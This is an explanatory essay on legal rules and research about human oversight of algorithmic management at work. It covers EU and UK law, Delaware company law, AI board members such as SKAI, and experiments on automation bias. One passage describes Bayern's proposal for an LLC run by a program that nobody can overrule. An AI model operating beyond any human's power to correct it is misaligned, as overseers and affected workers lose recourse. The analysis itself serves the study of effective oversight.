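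German food delivery also shows that a national law could leave unclear who is accountable to the worker. Many couriers in Germany work for subcontractors rather than for the platform whose app directs them. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe how the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, called on the government to present a draft law before the deadline. The Bundesrat suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracting. Without such a rule, a platform could say that it had only closed an account, and the subcontractor could say that it had dismissed the courier only because the courier no longer had an account. The directive requires member states to give workers hired through intermediaries equal protection, but each state has to work out how.

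The Commission responded mildly on the day of the deadline, calling on states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which can fine them, but in the meantime the delay costs the platforms nothing.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

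The AI Act's duties depend on a system's purpose. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. The duties apply even if the system only advises a manager. Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people.

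The rules divide responsibility between the provider, usually the company that built the system, and the deployer, here the employer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

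The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system. The logs could help in a dispute because they may show what the system recommended and when. The warehouse worker's employer might have to produce a record showing the gap in the scanner data.

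The AI Act's oversight rules do not require a human to decide each case. An employer could comply by having a trained person supervise a system that dismisses people, with the power to stop it or reverse its decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR would still normally forbid a dismissal that no one had considered individually. The AI Act also requires that the people supervising the system be able to do their job, which the GDPR covers only indirectly.

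The two laws also cover different software. The AI Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover an attendance system that adds up points and dismisses anyone who reaches 12. Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple, so it would give a worker dismissed by such a system better protection.

Under the EU's AI Act, people who suffer significant harm from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. But the Act does not give workers a right to have the decision reversed.

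These employment duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the omnibus reforms postponed them to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, describes the reform as an attempt to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection. For workers, the delay means another 16 months in which an employer can use such a system without having to give its overseers the training and authority the Act requires.

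### Proposals for all workers

Most workers in the EU, such as employees in ordinary shops and warehouses, do not work through platforms and have no equivalent of the directive's protection. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would extend similar rules to all workers. The Parliament wanted humans to make decisions about hiring, dismissal, contract renewal and changes in pay. Only the Commission can formally propose the law.

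The same month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers about a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. The Commission says in *Future of Work in Europe* that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight. No EU law yet sets a general rule that a human must make the decision to dismiss an employee. The table compares the rules Europe has adopted so far.

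| Rule | Trigger | What the human must do | Who can complain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a meaningful part in the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene if the person asks | The person affected, to a data protection authority or a court | In force since 2018; changes under negotiation |
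| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene afterwards if the person asks | The person affected, to the data protection regulator or a court | In force since February 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension or termination of a platform worker's account or contract, or equivalent harm | Take the decision; review it if the worker asks | Platform workers, including the self-employed, and their representatives | Deadline passed on 2 December; four of 27 states met it |
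| AI Act, employment duties | Use of a high-risk AI system for recruiting or managing workers | Oversee the system, with the competence and authority to override it | Anyone who suspects a breach, to the market surveillance authority | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

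## Company law: who may hold a manager's office

SB 947 and Article 22 regulate individual decisions, so applying them requires finding out how an employer reached each one. Company law also reserves a role for humans, but by regulating who may hold an office. It requires some or all of a company's directors to be human, and mostly leaves open how they, or the people who work for them, decide whom to dismiss.

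### Human directors in Delaware and Britain

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every member of a corporation's board to be a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. An AI system therefore cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation.

Britain is less strict. Section 155 of the Companies Act requires at least one director to be a natural person. The official notes on the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) explain that any legal person, including another company, can fill the remaining seats. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot take one of those seats, but a company that does whatever its software recommends can. Suppose a board has one human director and two corporate directors, and the same program determines how both companies vote. The board complies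 with section 155, yet the program controls two of the three votes, enough to override the human director on every decision. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015. Once it takes effect, only natural persons will be able to serve as directors unless regulations make an exception, according to Company Law Club's *Number of Directors*.

These rules are much easier to enforce than a duty to review dismissals. Britain publishes the names of company directors, so anyone can check whether a company has a human director, and the government can order a company that lacks one to make an appointment. But checking whether a supervisor really examined a scanner log requires records that only the employer holds.

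The rules also have gaps. Section 142 of the Delaware law lets a company's bylaws or board determine how to choose officers, such as the chief executive, and does not require officers to be natural persons. But it mentions the "person" who holds an office, so a court might still conclude that software cannot be an officer. A limited liability company (LLC), a popular alternative to the corporation, does not need a board.

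### What a board can delegate

Under section 141(a), a corporation's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to delegate daily management, as they must in a company with thousands of employees. The board can authorise a chief executive to run the company, the chief executive can authorise a head of personnel to handle discipline, and the head of personnel can buy software that does it.

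Delaware law reserves a few matters for directors. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a board can hand nearly all its authority to a committee, but only directors can sit on the committee. In most corporations, even a committee of directors cannot change the bylaws or approve a merger that needs a stockholder vote. None of these matters involves hiring, scheduling or dismissing ordinary workers, so a Delaware board could let software make all of those decisions without breaking section 141.

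However, a board cannot give away all its power. In a 2024 ruling, Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery relied on section 141(a) to strike down much of an agreement requiring the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's approval for many board decisions. The legislature responded the same year by allowing corporations to make such agreements with their stockholders, so the ruling is now mostly of historical interest. The new permission does not obviously extend to a software supplier that owns no stock, so a contract forbidding the board to overrule the supplier's system would still be risky.

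Delaware lets some small corporations operate without a board. Their stockholders manage the business instead and take on all the liabilities of directors (Justia, *2020 Delaware Code*, 2020), so this exception does not let software take the board's place.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the corporation has chosen with reasonable care. The expert must be a "person", so a director who follows a chatbot's advice may have less protection than one who follows an employee's report, even if the employee copied the report from the same chatbot. This gives directors a reason to have a person present the software's output, but not necessarily to have that person check it.

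### The duty of oversight

Directors who delegate must still monitor what happens. In Delaware this duty goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such problems reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore what it reveals.

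For a long time these claims almost never succeeded. In 2019, however, the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had received warnings about contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety.

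A board that lets software run part of the business unchecked could be in a similar position. Suppose the company that owns the warehouse with the faulty scanner lets its software dismiss slow workers at every site. If the directors never arranged to be told whether these dismissals are legal, a stockholder could argue that they set up no oversight. If they read an audit showing that the system punishes workers for taking breaks the law guarantees, and did nothing, the stockholder could argue that they ignored a warning. Saying that they did not understand the software would not help them much, because their duty is to arrange for reports, which takes no technical knowledge.

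Officers can face the same claim. In 2023, Laster ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas. The officer was the global head of human resources, a post that in many companies would also include responsibility for software that disciplines staff.

This duty still offers workers little. Stockholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. They sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people it dismissed. The claims also mostly concern illegal conduct, while American employers can often dismiss someone for a poor reason without breaking any law. SB 947 will make some careless dismissals in California illegal, which gives directors there more to oversee, but its penalties are small for a large company. A board can also protect itself with a quarterly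 report on the system's errors, but the report would help workers only if the directors then had the errors corrected.

English law takes a similar view of delegation. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, one of its traders in Singapore, hid enormous losses. The court that disqualified three of the bank's former directors held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who perform them, but must still supervise the work. Directors would struggle to argue that a program needs less supervision than a trader.

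### VITAL, Tang Yu and Aiden Insight

Several companies have nonetheless announced that a machine has joined their leadership. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board with an equal vote on investments. VITAL assessed life sciences companies. It was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as an observer. But he also said the board had agreed not to invest in anything without VITAL's support. If the directors kept to this agreement, VITAL could block any investment, which no single human director could do by voting. The human directors remained legally answerable for decisions to invest or not to invest.

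NetDragon, a Chinese video game company, announced in 2022 that an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot" named Tang Yu would be rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company expected Tang Yu to speed up work, support daily decisions and help make the workplace fair. Chinese company law bars people who lack the legal capacity to act for themselves from senior management, so software could hardly have held the office legally. The subsidiary and its human managers remained answerable for how the subsidiary treated its staff.

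Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) was more careful. In 2024 it gave Aiden Insight, a system built by the technology company G42, a new position on its board as AI observer. Ospanov (2025) writes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Aiden follows the board's discussions live and offers analysis and recommendations. An observer is not a director and has no vote, so IHC's human directors answer for every decision, much as a manager who takes advice from software does.

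Other boards use AI without giving it a title. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, writes that Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis, and that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors and senior executives, and 49% of the directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should stay with humans.

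### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

On 26 September 2025 the Kazakh government, as sole shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a state fund that controls the national railway and much of the country's oil, gas and uranium industries. The fund announced SKAI in *First in the Region* (2025) as an independent member with voting rights, and said it would draw on regulations and on the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI attended six of the seven board meetings for which it was eligible that year, according to the attendance table in the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

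Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders raised this, the fund cited a separate law, under which its board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. As Ospanov argues, that provision establishes who chooses the directors, but not who is eligible. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator also says the appointment breaks the law.

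Absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots, also raises practical difficulties. The fund held 16 of its 21 board meetings in 2025 this way. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. Directors are not allowed to delegate their functions, and an employee who fills in a ballot for SKAI may be doing a director's job. If SKAI's vote does not count, the board may also have to recheck whether enough members took part.

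SKAI could decide a question if the six humans on the fund's board split three to three, unless the fund's rules give the chairman a casting vote. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a stock exchange document for the railway company, lists the six as the prime minister, the fund's chief executive and four independent directors, alongside SKAI. The chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but this does not show that its vote has ever changed a result.

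The ban on non-human directors has not removed SKAI, partly because few people can enforce it. According to Ospanov, only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, can challenge a board decision in court. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and a director who sued would be challenging a board that the prime minister chairs. Ospanov recommends that investors ask the fund for written assurances of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part. The railway document now calls SKAI an "additional member on a pilot basis", a more modest description than independent director, but SKAI remains on the board.

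The people who run the fund have faced consequences that SKAI could not. On 11 November 2026, investigators detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). The case has no known connection with SKAI. The president appointed a new chief executive in December, and the performance of the fund's managers is due for assessment by the end of March 2027.

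These cases suggest that a machine's title is a poor guide to its influence. VITAL seems to have had a veto as an observer, while SKAI may have voted at six meetings without affecting anything. A law that regulates only titles could therefore prohibit SKAI's appointment but allow VITAL's arrangement.

### State bills on AI personhood and office

Some American legislators want to make the exclusion of machines explicit. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as quoted in News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. A bill in the Missouri House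 of Representatives uses almost the same language and would void any appointment of an AI system to these roles.

The enacted state laws deal with AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, which passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's legislature passed one in April, and AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

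Laws that deny personhood to AI prevent a company from arguing that its software is a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada implied something like this in the Moffatt case, and the argument failed even without such a statute. These laws therefore mainly guard against courts changing their approach in the future. The Regulatory Review objects that they settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues, but a legislature can repeal its own statute.

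Ohio's ban on holding office would go further than Delaware-style rules, which cover directors but do not clearly cover officers or the managers of an LLC. Its effect on workers would depend on what "manager" means. If the word covers anyone who runs a shop, Andon Labs could not have Luna manage one in Ohio, but it could call Luna an assistant, give an employee the title of manager and have that employee approve whatever Luna recommends. If the word covers only formal offices in a company, the ban would not affect Luna, because Andon Labs is the employer and Luna holds no such office. In either case, a rule about who must explain a decision would better serve Claggett's aim of making a human answer for it.

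### The case for letting software run a company

Stephen Bainbridge argues on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2017) that requiring company directors to be natural persons prevents a useful experiment. He and Todd Henderson would let a company hire a service firm as its board, much as it hires an auditor. Their proposal is about firms of people, but such a firm could use software for most of its work. It would also have money to pay damages, a reputation to protect and staff whom a court could question, so it might be easier to hold accountable than a part-time director.

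Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that software might already be able to control an American company without any people in it. Someone would set up an LLC with an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a given program determines. That person would then leave, and the LLC might continue to exist without members. Because the LLC is a legal person, the program could in effect own property and sign contracts through it. Denying personhood to AI would not clearly prevent this, because the LLC, not the program, would be the legal person.

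Critics reply that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, and that a court could refuse to enforce an agreement designed to avoid this. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepts that such companies are possible but considers them dangerous. They would especially appeal to criminals, because the authorities could not arrest or deter anyone inside the company.

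Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers board meetings, tells Birchall that AI can quickly absorb years of data and challenge a director who is ignoring the facts. A company can get these benefits by using AI as an adviser. Giving it control of the company as well is worthwhile only if human directors would often reject good advice, and Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, doubts that they can test whether an algorithm is right. If they cannot, they also cannot reliably tell when it is safe to let the algorithm decide alone.

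A service firm could send someone to explain a worker's dismissal and reverse it. A company without members could carry insurance and pay the worker compensation, but its founder would have left, and under Bayern's operating agreement nobody could overrule the program.

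## What a human reviewer changes

Most rules on automated decisions, including those in California and Europe, depend on a person to check the software. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveys similar "human-in-the-loop" laws in the United States. Many employers already have such reviewers. In a 2024 ResumeBuilder survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

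A reviewer protects workers only if the review changes some decisions for the better. Whether that happens depends largely on how people respond to a machine's answer.

### Why reviewers tend to agree

Automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of mistake. A supervisor may approve a dismissal because the software wrongly recommended it, or may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Reviewing recommendations can prevent only the first kind. For example, a recruiter who checks only the software's shortlist does not see the good applicants it left out.

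Much of the early research on this bias concerned aircraft cockpits and control rooms. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that the bias affected experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions could not prevent it. Recruiters seem to behave similarly. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were openly sceptical of AI still tended to accept its advice, even when that advice was inconsistent.

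Ordinary working conditions encourage supervisors to accept the system's recommendations. A supervisor with 60 files to review in four hours has four minutes for each. If the last 50 recommendations were right, checking the next one carefully can seem like wasted effort. And a supervisor who has only the system's data, like the one who recalculated the picking rate from the scanner log, has nothing that could contradict the recommendation.

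Explanations from the software do not reliably help. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several fields. It describes how detailed explanations can overload people, who then fall back on trusting the machine, and how people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. It also describes the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. The same reviewer could therefore approve everything for months and then, after seeing one error, start overturning good recommendations.

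### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues tested how much biased advice affects people who screen job candidates. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave each four hiring tasks. In each task, the participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention.

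Participants did the first task without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated but attributed to an AI system. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased and one favoured a single racial group completely. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates. For some participants, the researchers reversed this bias to favour non-white candidates.

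The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 decisions. An attentive participant had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so each decision favoured either the white or the non-white pair. The table shows what percentage of the time the advice and the participants favoured white candidates.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
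|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Balanced | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Completely favours white candidates | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Completely favours non-white candidates | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from it. They resisted only when the bias was total, and then went against the advice in at most about 15% of decisions.

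Disliking the advice gave participants only limited protection from its influence. Among those who called the recommendations poor, advice that completely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs still reduced the chance of favouring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. These findings come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main result.

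One possible remedy is to have reviewers first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington's publicity (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants did this, but in the paper the drop is only a trend. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

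The participants were not managers and would not have to justify their choices. Reviewers who expect to justify theirs might resist bad advice more often. But the researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 decisions because the participant picked the unqualified candidate, so the results describe the more attentive reviewers.

The experiment also shows why checking one case at a time can miss discrimination. Because the candidates were equally qualified, each shortlist was defensible on its own, and a manager reviewing only one could not see the bias. Someone has to compare hundreds of shortlists to detect it, which is a different job from approving or rejecting a recommendation.

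### When disagreement needs a defence

Managers also have to consider how colleagues will react if they overrule the software. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

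The team acts as a forum, in Bovens's sense, only for people who overrule the software. Reviewers face questions when they rightly reject a recommendation but not when they wrongly approve one. A cautious reviewer will therefore approve doubtful cases, even without automation bias.

The doctors in the study, by contrast, expected to evaluate the software's suggestions and override them, and one radiologist said that doctors "make the final call". This suggests that the drawbacks of disagreeing come largely from the organisation, not the software. But the sample is small, and medicine differs from management in other ways, including the long training that gives doctors grounds for disagreeing.

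Bank staff had the least control. An automated system approved or rejected loans, and staff had to explain the results to customers. One loan officer saw two very similar applicants get opposite decisions and could only tell the customer he did not know why. Two branch managers had customers whose bankruptcies followed medical problems or natural disasters, but the system gave the managers few ways to take this into account. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers must still answer for decisions they no longer have the authority to make.

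Supervisors can end up in the same position. *Caught in the Loop*, by Furkan Özdemir and colleagues (2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), examines how algorithmic management disempowers frontline supervisors. According to Lee and colleagues, the paper reports that these supervisors take on accountability for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. In *The hollowing of the manager*, Enstroem (2026) uses "bounded agency" for the way algorithms and procedures limit a manager's discretion.

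Some managers do resist. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report on software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas. Managers have overridden it, disabled it or found ways around it, and Amazon plans stricter enforcement in response. These managers evidently did not trust the software too much. But if the company treats overrides as disobedience, managers will have a reason to stop making them, even when the software is wrong.

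### Reviewers as cover

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a weak reviewer can be worse than none. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human reviewer seems to remove the danger. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame can fall on the frontline employee who was supposed to catch the mistake instead of on the officials who chose the system.

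Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification. An employer could similarly test its supervisors before letting software recommend dismissals. It could give them 100 old files, ten of which contain known mistakes, and count how many of those ten they find. If they find two, their approval offers workers little protection.

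It is hard to test whether oversight rules make flawed systems more acceptable, because nobody knows how many organisations would have rejected those systems without the rules. California's SB 947 fits Green's account in one respect, since it allows a dismissal to rely primarily on software only with human corroboration. Without the option of requiring corroboration, legislators would have had to choose between forbidding such reliance and allowing it without a check.

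In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), technology policy researcher Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process in which a human only rubber-stamps the result. His examples include social media moderation and border searches based on airline passenger records. Such a process may escape rules on fully automated decisions, though the SCHUFA and Uber rulings have since made this harder under Article 22.

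ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payments for routine procedures. A commentary from the business school IMD argues that once the company trusted the algorithm, it kept humans in the process only to comply with regulations.

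In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest person. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who had only limited control over complex automated systems.

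The supervisor in the warehouse could end up in this position. If the dismissed worker proves that the scanner was offline, the employer can point out that a supervisor approved the decision. But the employer gave the supervisor only the scanner log and a few minutes to check it. Disciplining the supervisor would look like accountability, but the software, the quota and the review procedure would stay the same.

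In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a related error by lawmakers the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers make this error when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that each will contribute its strengths. As the Washington experiment showed, people who work with a machine behave differently from people who decide alone, so the law also has to cover how people and machines work together.

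### When reviewers do catch mistakes

The best counterexample comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

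These were trained employees making real decisions. They did not know that the scores were faulty, but they had the caller's account and could consult county records. A warehouse supervisor who talked to the worker and checked the scanner's maintenance history would be in a similar position, unlike one who only repeats the software's calculation.

Some warehouse managers already seek such information. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, a study of Amazon's warehouses, Cheon and Erickson (2025) call the managers there "context probers". They argue that these managers keep some say in decisions alongside the tracking system, contrary to theories that the algorithm leaves them none. The study does not show how often a manager's questions save a worker from discipline, but it shows that heavy monitoring and human judgement can coexist.

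People may also make fairer decisions when they have time to think. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching CVs themselves, software matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. It found that the recruiters' own lists were fairer to women and men than lists from the software alone, and that more human deliberation led to fairer results. However, recruiters who search for themselves are not reviewing a machine's answer, so part of the advantage may disappear when they see a recommendation first.

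An employer can preserve that advantage by asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar techniques in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The techniques reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If an employer lets reviewers choose the most convenient interface, they may therefore choose the one that does least to prevent overreliance.

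Software can also improve human decisions by supplying new information. In *Better Together* (2025), job finalists chosen with information from an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from their CVs. This is good evidence for using AI interviews to inform hiring, but weaker evidence about the effect of human review. The gain may come entirely from the AI interview, and the comparison does not show whether the software would have done as well alone.

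The people affected by a system are sometimes its best reviewers. Wikipedia's ClueBot automatically removes edits that it classifies as vandalism. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study of the weeks of public debate during the bot's approval process. The bot then caught about 70% of vandalism, but contributors objected to letting it overrule people. In response, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. The contributors were volunteers who knew the work and could object in public without risking their pay. Few warehouse workers are in that position, though a union could raise similar objections for them.

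### Reviewing a machine that is usually right

The case for reviewers weakens as software improves. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 30 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those mistakes saves 15 workers from wrongful dismissal. But if the same reviewer overturns 2% of the 970 correct recommendations, that adds about 19 mistakes, and the company makes more errors with the review than without it.

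More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a machine's recommendations are wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes can overturn at most about 1.5% of the correct recommendations before the review does more harm than good. If the error rate falls to 0.3%, the limit falls to about 0.15%. The reviewer is also likely to catch a smaller share of mistakes as they become rarer. At an error rate of 0.3%, someone who checks 20 files a day would see a wrong one about every 17 working days and would get little practice in spotting mistakes.

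In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. AI has improved a great deal since those studies, so cases where the AI is more accurate are probably more common now.

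The calculation changes if some errors matter more than others. If wrongly dismissing a worker is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping one, the reviewer in the example can overturn up to about 15% of the correct recommendations when the error rate is 3%, and up to about 1.5% when it is 0.3%. An employer may not accept that weighting, because keeping an unsuitable worker harms the employer, while a wrongful dismissal mostly harms the worker.

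Workers can also tell the reviewer which cases deserve attention. Suppose that three of 1,000 recommended dismissals are wrong, and that those three workers object, along with 30 others. One in 11 of the contested recommendations is then wrong, compared with one in 333 overall. A reviewer who hears these objections is more likely to find a mistake than one who skims every file. The reviewer also learns things the system may not have recorded, such as a battery failure on Tuesday. This works only if workers know what the software recorded about them and can respond before they lose their jobs.

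A reviewer could be useful without making decisions more accurate. Crootof and colleagues distinguish correcting a system's errors from other jobs a human may do, such as giving reasons or protecting the dignity of the person affected. A worker who is correctly dismissed still has an interest in hearing why from someone who can answer questions. An employer could therefore normally follow an accurate system, but have a manager hear the worker and explain the decision before it takes effect. The manager would reverse the decision if the worker showed that the record was wrong or incomplete, but not merely because the manager would have decided differently.

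That manager could offer the worker no more than the loan officer could offer his customer, unless the manager understood the decision and had the power to reverse it.

### Signs of real review

Courts, regulators and unions usually cannot watch reviewers work, so they rely on the evidence that reviews leave. The most obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate may only mean that the software is usually right. A higher rate is not necessarily better, because reviewers may overturn the wrong cases, protect their friends or, like Amazon's managers, object to the software as a whole.

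A more informative measure is whether overrides are concentrated in cases where the software was wrong, as they were in Allegheny County. An employer can test this by adding a few files with known mistakes to reviewers' normal workload and stopping any approved ones from taking effect. The test shows whether reviewers catch that kind of mistake, but not how they handle errors that nobody thought to include, such as a quota that ignores legally protected breaks.

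Time per case is easy to measure, and a very short time can rule out a real review. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds or a dismissal in ten. A longer time proves much less, because a reviewer may leave a file open while answering email. The participants in Washington had four minutes for each task and still followed biased advice. Averages can also mislead, because a supervisor may spend an hour on one difficult case and approve the next 50 immediately.

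If a file contains separate evidence, such as a conversation with the worker or a maintenance record for the scanner, the reviewer could have discovered a mistake in the software's data. Some evidence only looks separate. A supervisor who reads a worker's low score and then writes a poor evaluation may be repeating the score in other words. An evaluation written before the score is harder to dismiss as a copy. Even good evidence does not show that the reviewer considered it, though the reviewer is more likely to have done so if the written reasons address the worker's explanation.

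A reviewer's power to reverse a decision depends partly on job descriptions and software settings. If the reviewer's screen has no button for rejecting a recommendation, or if every rejection needs a senior manager's consent, the reviewer has limited power whatever the policy states. Past reversals that took effect are better evidence that supervisors can override the system than a written policy or a company's assurance, such as Amazon's about its Baltimore warehouse.

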